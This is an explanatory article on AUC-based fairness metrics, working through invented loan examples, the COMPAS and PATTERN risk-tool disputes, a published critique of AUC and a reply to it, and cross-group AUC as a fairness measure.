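# AUC-based fairness metrics for ranking and matching systems: what they measure and where they mislead

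## Scores, thresholds and the area under the ROC curve

AUC-based fairness metrics measure how evenly a scoring system works across groups of people. Such a system gives each case a score, and a higher score means that the case is more likely to be a positive, such as a borrower who will repay or a pair of hospital records that describe the same patient. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative. If the AUC is .90 for men and .75 for women, an auditor has some reason to suspect that the system serves women worse.

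Computing an AUC requires scores and true labels but no threshold, which is the cut-off at or above which a score counts as a positive decision. Most other measures of group fairness need one. They suit a bank that lends to everybody at or above a fixed score, because each applicant either got the loan or did not, but they are harder to apply where a system has no fixed threshold or has several.

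### Why some systems have no single threshold

Software that matches candidates to jobs returns an ordered shortlist rather than a yes-or-no decision about each person. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) notes that recruiters give the people at the top a disproportionate share of their attention. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026), a paper on ranking fairness, uses a common model of this behaviour in which the chance that a user looks at an item depends only on its position and is zero past some position K. This cutoff is a rank rather than a score, and the same score may place a candidate third for one job and fortieth for another.

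Record matching, or entity matching, means deciding which pairs of records refer to the same real-world entity. Matching software typically gives each pair a score between 0 and 1 and lets the user decide how to use it. A user can set a threshold and treat pairs that score above it as matches. Moslemi and Milani (2024), in *Reducing Biases in Record Matching Through Scores Calibration*, explain that lowering the threshold finds more true matches but also merges more records that belong to different people. Some users set no threshold and instead have the software list the most likely matches or send uncertain pairs to a human reviewer.

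Britain's Ministry of Justice built Splink, an open-source matching tool, and uses it to link court, prison and probation records for academic researchers. According to the ministry's *Data First (Splink)*, published in December 2024, researchers receive the links at high, medium and low confidence thresholds and decide which kind of error would do less harm to their study. In other uses, staff see a list of possible matches and make the final decision, according to the ministry's *Splink Master Record*. The ministry could not publish one correct cut-off for everybody. White (2025), in *Automatically finding threshold in probabilistic linkage*, ruled out a constant threshold for work with Splink at the Office for National Statistics because the range of scores changes with the administrative data.

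Decision-makers usually apply a threshold to a risk score, and often more than one. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide *What is a credit score?*, companies use credit scores to decide whether to offer a loan, at what interest rate and with what credit limit, and also to screen tenants and sell insurance. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, give similar examples: courts and probation services match the intensity of support to the risk of reoffending, hospitals use scores for triage, and cities use them to decide which sites to inspect first. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Misuse of AUC*, add that many risk tools divide one score into several bands, each with its own level of intervention. An audit at one threshold therefore covers only one of these decisions.

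### Errors at one threshold

This example uses sixteen invented loan applicants, eight in group A and eight in group B. A positive is an applicant who would repay. Each group has four positives and four negatives, so both have a base rate (the share of cases that are positive) of .50.

| Two-group example | Scores of positives | Scores of negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | .95, .90, .50, .45 | .60, .55, .20, .10 |
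| Group B | .80, .75, .70, .65 | .85, .40, .30, .15 |

Suppose the bank lends to applicants who score .62 or above. Every applicant then falls into one of the four cells of the confusion matrix. True positives get the loan and repay it, while false positives get the loan and default. False negatives are denied the loan but would have repaid it, and true negatives are denied the loan and would have defaulted. The usual rates are ratios of the counts in these cells.

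| At threshold .62 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | 2 | 4 |
| False negatives (FN) | 2 | 0 |
| False positives (FP) | 0 | 1 |
| True negatives (TN) | 4 | 3 |
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall: TP / (TP + FN) | .50 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate (FPR): FP / (FP + TN) | 0 | .25 |
| Precision: TP / (TP + FP) | 1.00 | .80 |
| F1: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | .67 | .89 |

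The TPR is the share of positives that score at or above the threshold, and the FPR is the same share among negatives. Precision is the share of positives among everyone at or above the threshold, such as the share of applicants who repaid among those who got a loan. It therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the scores.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the smaller of the two than their ordinary average is. Group A's ordinary average would be .75, but its F1 is .67. The Ministry of Justice's *Edge Metrics*, in the Splink documentation, advises against judging a model by precision or recall alone. Either can be perfect when the decisions are poor, as when a test picks out one known cancer patient and clears everybody else (perfect precision) or a judge convicts every defendant (perfect recall). F1 penalizes both, though it ignores true negatives.

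At a threshold of .62, the bank refuses loans to half the good borrowers in group A and to none in group B, so an applicant would say it treats group A worse. A lender worried about defaults would say group B, where one loan in five goes bad. The answer depends on which error does the harm, and that varies from one use to the next. *Through the Fairness Lens* (Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two uses of record matching. When an airline checks passengers against a no-fly list, a false match harms the passenger. When a shop checks its customers against a list of big spenders to send them special offers, a missed match does the harm.

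As the threshold rises, some true positives become false negatives and some false positives become true negatives, so TPR and FPR can only fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, but not always.

All of these rates assume that the true label is known, which is reasonable for an old loan but doubtful for a pair of records. For the linked justice data, the Ministry of Justice has people label a sample of pairs by hand, but it does not treat their labels as ground truth because people cannot be sure of the answer and different labellers disagree.

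### Four criteria for comparing groups

Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. With S for the score and t for the threshold,

P(S ≥ t | group A) = P(S ≥ t | group B).

At a threshold of .62, the bank lends to two of the eight applicants in group A and five of the eight in group B, or .25 against .625, so demographic parity fails. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections to demographic parity. First, a bank could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and lending at random in the other, as long as it lent to the same percentage of each. Second, where base rates differ, it rules out even a perfect predictor. If 60% of one group and 40% of another would repay, a bank that made no mistakes would lend to 60% and 40%, which violates parity.

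Their alternative takes the true label into account. Equal opportunity requires equal TPRs, so that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. Equalized odds requires equal TPRs and equal FPRs. In the two-group example, the TPRs differ by .50 and the FPRs by .25, so both criteria fail. Moslemi and Milani measure the violation of equalized odds by adding the two gaps, which gives .75 here.

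A system can meet any of these criteria at one threshold and fail it at another. Hardt and colleagues also defined equalized odds for the score itself, requiring that the distribution of scores among people with the same true label not depend on the group. A score that meets this condition satisfies equalized odds at every threshold, so the condition is much stronger than equality at a single threshold.

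Calibration within groups concerns the meaning of the number. It holds if, among the cases of a group with score r, a share r is positive:

P(positive | S = r, group A) = P(positive | S = r, group B) = r.

If the scores are calibrated within groups, 70% of the people with a score of .70 should repay, in group A and in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if a .70 meant an 80% chance of repayment in one group and 60% in the other, anyone using the score would have a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. Calibration only makes sense for scores that are probabilities, so a credit score between 300 and 850 would need converting first. Checking it also takes many cases. In the two-group example, no two applicants in the same group share a score, so we can't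 tell from it whether the bank's scores are calibrated.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration within groups conflicts with a close relative of equalized odds, which requires the same average score for the positives in both groups and the same average score for the negatives. A score can have all these properties only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. In most real cases, an auditor therefore has to choose among the criteria, and a system that passes one may well fail another.

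### The ROC curve and what its area means

The ROC curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis at every threshold. For group A, it starts at the bottom left with a threshold above .95, where nobody gets a loan and both rates are 0. Lowering the threshold past .95 and .90 approves two positives, which raises the TPR to .50. The next two scores, .60 and .55, belong to negatives, so the curve moves right to an FPR of .50. The positives at .50 and .45 then raise the TPR to 1.00, and the last two negatives take the curve to the top right corner.

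The area under this staircase divides into four columns, one for each negative, each a quarter of the plot's width. A column's height is the TPR when the threshold reaches that negative's score, which is the share of positives that score higher than the negative. The height is .50 for the negatives at .60 and .55 and 1.00 for those at .20 and .10, so the area is ¼ × (.50 + .50 + 1.00 + 1.00) = .75.

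Counting pairs gives the same number. Four positives and four negatives make sixteen pairs. The positives at .95 and .90 outscore all four negatives, which is eight pairs. Those at .50 and .45 outscore only the negatives at .20 and .10, which is four more. Twelve pairs out of sixteen are in the right order, and 12/16 = .75. The two calculations must agree, because the columns are the same pairs sorted by negative. In general, with m positives and n negatives,

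AUC = (number of pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × number of ties) / (m × n).

Ties count half because a tied positive and negative cross the threshold together, so the curve moves diagonally and leaves half of that pair's rectangle under it. For a continuous score, the sum becomes an integral. Kallus and Zhou write it as the area under TPR as a function of FPR, and it equals P(S₁ > S₀), where S₁ is the score of a random positive and S₀ is the score of a random negative.

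Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this interpretation to radiologists using 109 CT scans that one reader had rated from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of the patients, 51 had a disease and 58 did not, which makes 2,958 pairs. The diseased patient's scan had the higher rating in 2,487 pairs and the same rating in another 310. Counting each tie as half gives 2,642, or an AUC of .893. This can be read as the reader's expected success rate if shown two scans side by side, one from each kind of patient, and asked which patient had the disease. This interpretation doesn't depend on the shape of the score distributions. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of .911, and Hanley and McNeil attributed the difference to the scale having only five categories.

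An AUC of 1 means that every positive scores higher than every negative, while random scores give an AUC of .50 on average. Only the order of the scores matters. If the bank halved every score in group A, their order would not change and the AUC would still be .75, but any scores that had been calibrated would no longer be.

AUC also differs from accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues constructed two rankings of ten cases, five of them positive, with the threshold in the middle. The ranking with an AUC of .84 gets six decisions right, and the one with an AUC of .64 gets eight. The second ranking's two errors are a negative at the very top and a positive at the very bottom, which together put nine of the 25 positive-negative pairs in the wrong order.

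### Which group a pair of records belongs to

A loan applicant belongs to a group, but in record matching each case is a pair of records, and one may describe a woman and the other a man. Evaluators must decide how to count such mixed pairs before they can compute a TPR or an AUC for a group.

Moslemi and Milani count a pair as a minority pair if either record belongs to the minority, and as a majority pair only if both belong to the majority. They do this because mismatches may fall disproportionately on minority records. *Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching* (2024) uses the same rule and explains that a minority person may be harmed by a false match with someone from either group or by a missed match.

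Shahbazi and colleagues propose two other ways to assign pairs of records to groups. In single fairness, a pair counts for a group if either record belongs to it, so a mixed pair counts for both groups. In pairwise fairness, each combination of groups gets its own figures.

The choice matters more than it may seem. Suppose two databases each hold one record for each of the same 1,000 people, 200 of whom are from the minority. There are a million pairs of records across the two databases, of which 1,000 are true matches.

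| Rule | Category | Pairs | True matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority if either record is (Moslemi and Milani) | Minority | 360,000 | 200 |
| | Majority | 640,000 | 800 |
| Single (Shahbazi and colleagues) | Minority | 360,000 | 200 |
| | Majority | 960,000 | 800 |
| Pairwise (Shahbazi and colleagues) | Minority–minority | 40,000 | 200 |
| | Minority–majority | 320,000 | 0 |
| | Majority–majority | 640,000 | 800 |

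A mixed pair can be a true match only if one database has the person's group wrong. Under the pairwise rule, the mixed category therefore has no positives, so it has an FPR but no TPR or AUC. Under the either-record rule, mixed pairs make up 89% of the minority's negatives, which could make a matcher look better than it is. Shahbazi and colleagues found unfair matching where names within one group resemble each other more closely. If that group is the minority, the hard cases are pairs of two different minority people. These pairs are only 11% of the negatives in the minority's AUC, so a matcher could confuse many of them while the group's overall AUC stayed high.

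## Comparing AUC within each group, and the dispute over what equal values prove

The simplest way to turn AUC into a fairness metric is to compute it separately for each group and compare the values. A within-group AUC uses only the positives and negatives of one group. For women applying for loans, it is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who would repay outscores a randomly chosen woman who would default. The AUC gap is the difference between two groups' within-group AUCs. With more than two groups, an auditor can subtract the lowest value from the highest.

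A gap in AUC between groups means the score sorts the members of one group better than those of another. Suppose a lender has detailed records on people with long credit histories and almost nothing on recent immigrants. Its score will put many immigrants who would repay below immigrants who would default, so the AUC for immigrants will be low. Changing the threshold doesn't help much, because any cut through a badly sorted list lets in defaulters or shuts out good borrowers. The lender needs better data or a better model for that group.

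Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a screening tool to estimate whether a child reported to its welfare agency will later be removed from home. According to Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, the developers found an AUC of .77 for non-Black children and .74 for Black children, and took this as a sign that the tool was slightly better at predicting outcomes for non-Black children. The .03 gap means the tool puts about three more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order when both children are Black than when neither is.

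In the two-group example, both groups have an AUC of .75, so the AUC gap is zero. In group B, all four positives outscore the negatives at .40, .30 and .15, but none outscores the negative at .85, so 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order. Yet at a threshold of .62, the TPRs are .50 and 1.00. A later section explains how ROC curves with equal areas can differ this much at one threshold. There is also a simpler way to produce unequal treatment without changing either AUC.

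### Moving a whole group's scores

Suppose the bank halves every score in group B and keeps its threshold at .62.

| Group B | Scores of positives | Scores of negatives | AUC | TPR at .62 | FPR at .62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | .80, .75, .70, .65 | .85, .40, .30, .15 | .75 | 1.00 | .25 |
| Halved scores | .40, .375, .35, .325 | .425, .20, .15, .075 | .75 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody in group B gets a loan any more, though four of the eight would repay. The AUC stays at .75 because it depends only on order, which any strictly increasing function h preserves. Since h(s₁) > h(s₀) exactly when s₁ > s₀,

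P(h(S₁) > h(S₀)) = P(S₁ > S₀),

and ties remain ties. The bank could subtract .30 from every score in group B, or square them all, and the group's AUC would still be .75. Kallus and Zhou make use of this property: they rescale one group's scores to change how its members rank against the other group, while the group's own AUC stays the same.

Their formula for normally distributed scores shows why the position of a group on the scale drops out. If a group's positives have mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and its negatives have mean μ₀ and variance σ₀², then

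AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Only the difference between the two means appears. If one group has means of .75 and .25 and another has means of .55 and .05, their AUCs are equal as long as their variances are, even though the second group scores .20 lower throughout.

The AUC gap can therefore be zero even when a system lowers the score of every member of one group. The bank could undo the effect by halving group B's threshold as well, to .31, which would restore the original four good loans and one bad one. Whether it may do so is partly a legal question, and much of the dispute over the AUC gap depends on the answer.

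### Equal AUCs as a defence of COMPAS and PATTERN

The best-known use of equal AUCs as evidence of fairness is the company Northpointe's defense of its product COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people, citing true and false positive rates that differed by race at the boundary between "low" risk and the higher labels. Northpointe (now Equivant) responded with *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity* (2016), by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. According to Kallus and Zhou, "accuracy equity" meant that the within-group AUCs were equal. The company also relied on calibration and on predictive parity, which is equal precision.

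ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's could both be right, because equal areas under two ROC curves do not imply equal error rates at a given score threshold. The accuracy-equity figures support the claim that COMPAS ranked defendants about as well within the Black group as within the white group. They do not show whether a Black defendant got a higher score than a white defendant with the same chance of reoffending. Northpointe's calibration evidence bears on that question. Kallus and Zhou fitted their own model to the COMPAS data and found a slightly higher AUC for Black defendants (.737) than for white ones (.701), although the model ranked Black defendants far less favourably in comparisons across groups (.604 against .813), as the next section explains.

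The US First Step Act of 2018 required a risk assessment for everyone in federal prison, and the Department of Justice developed the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, or PATTERN. It has separate versions for men and women, and each gives one score for general recidivism (any rearrest or return to custody within three years) and one for violent recidivism. A positive here is a person who reoffends, so a false positive is someone the tool wrongly puts in a higher risk group.

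Critics told the U.S. Department of Justice that PATTERN might worsen racial disparities. In its January update, *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), the department replied that "PATTERN is a neutral assessment tool, as evidenced by the nearly equal scores" in the AUC analysis. The update gave these AUCs.

| Tool | White | African American | Hispanic | Other | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
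| Men, general | .81 | .78 | .78 | .83 | .05 |
| Men, violent | .80 | .75 | .78 | .82 | .07 |
| Women, general | .79 | .80 | .76 | .81 | .05 |
| Women, violent | .75 | .80 | .75 | .81 | .06 |

Allegheny County's developers treated a gap of .03 as a sign that their tool worked slightly better for one group, while the Department of Justice called gaps of up to .07 "nearly equal". Neither had a standard for how large a gap must be to matter. Even identical AUCs would not have shown that PATTERN was neutral, as the department's own consultants later found.

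### What the later PATTERN reviews found

The law requires an annual review of PATTERN. The fourth review, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019. It still gives an AUC for each racial and ethnic group, but it also compares error rates and tests whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate. These are its results for men on the general tool, with "medium" and "high" risk treated as positive decisions when calculating error rates.

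| Men, general tool | Reoffended within three years | AUC | TPR | FPR | Chance of reoffending compared with white men who have the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.2% | .799 | .63 | .19 | |
| Black | 50.0% | .753 | .77 | .41 | 6.6 points lower |
| Hispanic | 42.3% | .768 | .61 | .23 | 4.3 points lower |
| Native American | 72.4% | .734 | .75 | .41 | 12.5 points higher |
| Asian | 27.7% | .860 | .63 | .12 | 9.3 points lower |

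The AUCs for Black and Hispanic men differ by only .015. Yet among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN put 41% of Black men and 23% of Hispanic men in the higher risk groups. Base rates explain some of this difference, since even a well-calibrated score tends to give more false positives in a group that reoffends more often.

Base rates cannot explain the last column. The consultants calculated it by predicting reoffending from the PATTERN score and then adding race to the model. If a score means the same thing for everybody, adding race should not improve the prediction. But Black men were less likely to reoffend than white men with the same score, and Native American men were more likely to. The tool therefore overpredicted risk for Black men and underpredicted it for Native American men, although the two groups' AUCs differ by .019.

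The overprediction closely resembles the example of the halved scores, but with real data. The odds that a Black man would reoffend were .71 times those of a white man with the same score, and the review found no significant sign that this ratio changed as scores rose. In its other regressions, each extra point on the general scale raised the odds of reoffending by 5% or 6%. Together, these figures suggest that the scale placed Black men roughly six or seven points too high relative to white men. Subtracting that number from every Black man's score would leave the AUC for Black men unchanged at .753. But medium risk starts at 40 points, so a Black man with a score of 42 would drop to low risk.

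Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit towards early release for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes. Those rated low or minimum risk on both the general and violent scales can earn five more. A few points can therefore change how long someone stays in prison. On the violent scale, the bias was in the opposite direction. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be rearrested for violence than white men with the same score.

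The National Institute of Justice also reports that the consultants repeated the test on the data behind the 2019 and 2020 versions of the tool and got substantially similar results. So the tool was already overpredicting when the department declared it neutral. The department no longer infers neutrality from the AUCs. The 2024 report uses them to argue that PATTERN predicts well in all five groups, and says separately that it predicts differently across them. In April 2022, the attorney general moved the cut-offs between risk levels on the general scales, which reduced the tool's racial impact but could not affect any AUC.

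### The AUC gap in recent medical audits

Medical researchers still use the AUC gap as a main measure of fairness. In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) tested conventional and simulated quantum classifiers on photographs of skin lesions, grouped by skin type, and on chest X-rays, grouped by age. They chose the AUC gap because it does not depend on a single threshold. They gave demographic parity a minor role because base rates differ between groups. In their X-ray data, 28.5% of patients aged 40 or under had fluid around the lungs, compared with 45.6% of those over 60.

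Even without shifted scores, a shrinking AUC gap can mislead, because the gap shrinks when the best-served group does worse as well as when the worst-served group does better. A classifier that is useless for everybody has a gap of zero. Franco and colleagues therefore accepted a change to a model only if it reduced the gap and lowered overall AUC by no more than .02. Several of the models with the smallest gaps failed this test. The rule would be stronger if it applied to each group, because one group's AUC could fall by more than .02 while the overall AUC stayed within the limit, but they computed group AUCs only for the unmodified models. A model that gave every older patient a lower score could also pass if its overall AUC stayed within the limit.

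Other researchers in the field compare error rates instead. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of models that read photographs of the retina, measured gaps in demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds between age groups and between the sexes. These gaps tended to be larger in models with a higher overall AUC, so the model with the best AUC was often not the fairest.

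### The case against AUC

In *The Misuse of AUC* (2023), Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues argue that governments rely on AUC to choose and defend risk tools even though it cannot support the claims they make. Most of the paper's evidence concerns choosing between models rather than comparing groups. In *Reprogramming Recidivism* (2020), a law-review article on PATTERN, Cyphert had already called AUC a weak proxy for accuracy.

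**A higher AUC does not mean more correct decisions.** In the ten-case example in the previous section, the ranking with an AUC of .84 gets fewer decisions right than the one with .64, but only because its threshold is in the wrong place. Moving that threshold two positions in either direction raises its correct decisions from six to eight, the most the other ranking can get at any threshold. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues give a stronger example, in which each ranking uses its best threshold. The ranking with an AUC of .88 gets eight decisions right, and the one with .84 gets nine.

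The same argument applies to claims about how much better one tool is than another. The 2019 report on PATTERN's development called it "15% more predictive" than other criminal risk tools because its AUCs were about 15% higher than the average for those tools. But random scores give an AUC of .50, not zero. An AUC of .80 is about 14% higher than one of .70, but it is 50% further above chance. Neither percentage measures how many more decisions would be correct.

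**AUC leaves out the choice of threshold.** Every threshold implies a view of how bad the two kinds of error are. With m positives, n negatives, and costs C_FN and C_FP for a false negative and a false positive, the total cost of the errors at threshold t is

cost(t) = C_FN × m × (1 − TPR) + C_FP × n × FPR.

At the threshold that minimizes expected loss on a smooth ROC curve, the slope of the curve equals (n × C_FP) / (m × C_FN). The critique prints both formulas with the numbers of positives and negatives swapped. Similar misprints appear in its rank formula for AUC and in its standard error, which Hanley and McNeil give correctly. These misprints don't affect the argument, but they make the printed formulas unsafe to copy.

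A threshold can imply a judgment about how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, as PATTERN shows. Take a man on the boundary between low and medium risk, with probability p of reoffending. Putting him in the lower group has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and putting him in the higher group has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. The boundary is in the right place if the two are equal, so C_FN / C_FP = (1 − p) / p. On the men's violent scale, 10.3% of the low-risk group and 21.1% of the medium-risk group were rearrested for violence within three years, so p at the boundary should lie between those rates. The cut-off therefore makes sense if missing a violent reoffender is roughly four to nine times as bad as wrongly putting a man in the higher group. On the general scale, where the two rates are 31.4% and 58.9%, the ratio is between .7 and 2.2. People can reasonably disagree about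 these ratios, and a report that gives only AUCs omits them.

**AUC does not measure whether a score matches the true level of risk**, which Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call fit. They take a score that correctly sorts people into low, medium and high risk, then halve everyone's score. The AUC stays at 1, but under the old cut-offs the bottom band now includes both low-risk and medium-risk people, and the high-risk people fall in the middle band.

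The short passage on protected groups follows directly from this. It says that a badly fitted score can lead to different accuracy for different groups once somebody applies thresholds, and that practitioners still treat similar AUCs across groups as proof of neutrality. It cites Kallus and Zhou for the claim that equal AUCs do not prove fairness, but it attributes their result to AUC's inability to measure fit, which is not quite their argument. They object that a within-group AUC never compares a member of one group with a member of another, and good fit does not remove that problem. The model they fitted to the COMPAS data was well calibrated for both races and still ranked people very unevenly across them.

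The critique's case studies give more evidence about comparing groups. Besides PATTERN and the Allegheny tool, they include a child-welfare tool in Los Angeles County, whose developers used AUCs by race to assess its fairness, and a report on predicting which pupils will struggle at school, which treated an AUC of .70 as a benchmark for each racial group. These cases show that agencies do infer fairness from AUCs within each group, but Kallus and Zhou give a better proof that the inference is invalid. Halving one group's scores also shows this, because it lowers them relative to the other group's without changing the AUC within either group.

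### Testing the 7.5% error rate

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also try to work out PATTERN's error rate from its AUC. PATTERN's tool for predicting violent recidivism had an AUC of .77 to .78, in a sample where 15% of people were rearrested for violence. Using a formula that Corinna Cortes and Mehryar Mohri published in 2003, they conclude that the tool misclassifies about 7.5% of people in the average case.

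That average covers every ordering of the positives and negatives that produces a given number of errors at the threshold, and it weights each ordering equally. When negatives are far more common than positives, most of these orderings have nearly all their errors below the threshold, as missed positives. Among 1,000 people, 150 of them positive, a typical ordering with 75 errors has about 69 missed positives and 6 false alarms. Real risk scores do not produce errors in this pattern, and agencies do not choose thresholds to produce it.

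The 2024 review allows a direct check, though on a later version of the tool and a group with a somewhat higher base rate. On the men's violent scale, the AUC was .77, the FPR was .38, the TPR was .78 and 18.9% of the men were positives. The share of men misclassified was therefore

.189 × .22 + .811 × .38 = .35,

or 35%, nearly five times the critique's estimate. The Bureau of Prisons uses a low threshold that accepts many false alarms in order to miss fewer violent reoffenders. A different threshold would not have brought the error rate down to 7.5% either. If the scores of positives and negatives follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of .77 and a base rate of 15% give an error rate of about 14% at the best possible threshold. That barely improves on the 15% that comes from assuming nobody will reoffend.

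This step in the critique fails because an AUC does not determine an error rate, as the rest of the paper explains well.

### The reply

Baker, Bosch and colleagues defend AUC in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*. They work on predictive models in education and disclose that many of their papers use the metric. They agree that many agencies use AUC carelessly and that nobody should judge a model by AUC alone. Both papers also reject fixed labels for good and bad AUCs. The PATTERN reviews still use such labels, with .714 or above counted as "strong".

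The reply's first objection is right. The critique judges AUC by how well it agrees with accuracy, which is a poor standard because accuracy gives false positives and false negatives equal weight and depends heavily on the base rate. For example, at its current cut-off, PATTERN's violent scale for men classifies 65% of them correctly. A useless tool that put every man in the lower risk group would classify about 81% correctly, because 81% were not rearrested for violence, but its AUC would be .50.

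They add that in machine learning "accuracy" means the share of correct decisions, while officials often use the word to mean that a model predicts well. The school report that the critique accuses of confusing AUC with accuracy had a footnote explaining that it measured accuracy by AUC. The report therefore did not make a technical mistake, but a school administrator who reads that a tool identifies at-risk pupils with high accuracy may still expect most of its decisions to be correct.

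Baker and colleagues prefer AUC partly because it has a formula for its confidence interval, and they wrongly claim that accuracy has none and requires simulation. Accuracy on a test set is a proportion, so its standard error has a simpler formula than any of those for AUC. If a model with a fixed threshold gets a share p of n independent cases right, the number of correct decisions follows a binomial distribution and the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that is right in 80% of 500 cases, the usual 95% interval is .80 ± .035. Textbooks also give exact intervals for small samples.

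A broader objection is that most of the faults the critique finds in AUC apply to any metric used alone. Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts predicted individual outcomes well but had no effect on graduation rates, and using another measure of predictive performance would not have changed that. Accuracy, like AUC, does not measure calibration. Baker and colleagues concede that choosing models by AUC does little to prevent large differences between groups, but they say the same of every common performance metric that does not penalize such differences.

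That is true of choosing a model by its overall performance. It is less convincing as a defence of comparing AUCs between groups, because some comparisons do reveal a shift in one group's scores. In the two-group example, the bank makes the right decision for six of the eight applicants in group A and, with the original scores, for seven of the eight in group B. After it halves group B's scores, it is right about only four of them, the ones who would default. Accuracy in group B falls from .875 to .50 and TPR from 1.00 to 0, while the AUC does not change. Even accuracy would miss a smaller shift that moved no applicants across the threshold, but such a shift would not harm anyone at that threshold.

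### Whether each group can have its own threshold

The reply is strongest on systems whose thresholds are set after training. Baker and colleagues point out that developers often make a model fairer by training it first and then setting a different threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed. During training, these developers don't yet know where the thresholds will be, so they need a model that ranks people well over a wide range of scores. AUC, or a partial AUC that covers only the relevant range, is a sensible way to choose one. It also suits a tool that advises human decision-makers or triggers several interventions at different levels. To assess fairness itself, Baker and colleagues recommend a measure of the area between two groups' ROC curves, which a later section covers.

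This argument also explains when the AUC gap is useful. If each group can have its own threshold, a shift in one group's scores does no lasting harm, because whoever sets the thresholds can move that group's threshold by the same amount. How well the score separates positives from negatives within each group still matters, and the AUC gap compares this separation, averaged over all thresholds. If everyone has to face the same threshold, the shift matters and the AUC gap does not measure it. Kallus and Zhou note that a shared threshold tends to be the norm where the law restricts treating people differently because of their group. The shift also matters when candidates appear in a single ranked list, because they all compete for the same places.

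PATTERN uses both separate and shared scales. Men and women have separate scales and cut-offs, with medium risk for violence starting at 25 points for men and 12 for women, so a woman's score doesn't need to mean the same as a man's. Comparing the AUCs of the two versions is therefore a reasonable way to find out which sex the tool sorts better. Black and white men share a scale and cut-offs, so the six or seven points that no AUC can reflect may determine which of them earn the extra days towards release.

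## Comparing positives of one group with negatives of another

A within-group AUC cannot register a shift in one group's scores because it never compares that group's members with anybody else. Kallus and Zhou proposed a metric that does. Cross-group AUC, or xAUC, is the probability that a random positive of one group outscores a random negative of another:

xAUC(A, B) = P(S₁ᴬ > S₀ᴮ),

where S₁ᴬ is the score of a random positive in group A and S₀ᴮ is the score of a random negative in group B. The order of the letters matters. For a bank, xAUC(A, B) compares A's good borrowers with B's defaulters, and xAUC(B, A) compares B's good borrowers with A's defaulters, so no applicant appears in both. The xAUC disparity is the difference between them:

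ΔxAUC = xAUC(A, B) − xAUC(B, A).

If high scores bring a loan, a positive disparity favours group A. In the two-group example, the four possible comparisons come out as follows.

| | Negatives of A | Negatives of B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives of A | 12/16 = .75 | 14/16 = .875 |
| Positives of B | 16/16 = 1.00 | 12/16 = .75 |

The within-group AUCs are equal, but the xAUC disparity is .875 − 1.00 = −.125, which favours group B. The whole disparity comes from one applicant, the group B defaulter who scored .85, higher than two of group A's four good borrowers.

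The cross-ROC curve plots one group's TPR against the other group's FPR, and the area under it is the xAUC. At a threshold of .62, the curve for A's positives and B's negatives has an FPR of .25 and a TPR of .50. The curve for B's positives and A's negatives has an FPR of 0 and a TPR of 1.00. Each point uses the same threshold for both groups, so the metric suits a bank that must apply one threshold to everyone.

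Halving group B's scores leaves both within-group AUCs at .75 but changes the xAUC disparity from −.125 to .50. All of A's positives now outscore all of B's negatives, so xAUC(A, B) rises to 1.00. B's positives now outscore only the two lowest of A's negatives, so xAUC(B, A) falls to .50.

The formula for normally distributed scores explains why. For xAUC, the numerator is the mean of one group's positives minus the mean of the other group's negatives, so a shift in one group's scores no longer cancels out. In the earlier example, positives and negatives have means of .75 and .25 in one group and .55 and .05 in the other. If every distribution has a standard deviation of .25, both within-group AUCs are .92. But the higher-scoring group's positives outscore the other group's negatives 98% of the time, while the lower-scoring group's positives outscore the higher-scoring group's negatives only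 80% of the time.

### What a pooled AUC contains

An AUC computed on everybody together is a weighted mean of the four comparisons. The weight of each is the share of all positives that come from one group multiplied by the share of all negatives that come from the other (or the same) group. In the two-group example, every weight is ¼, so the pooled AUC is

¼ × (.75 + .875 + 1.00 + .75) = .844.

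That is higher than the AUC within either group, so a developer who reports only the pooled figure would overstate how well the score ranks applicants within each group.

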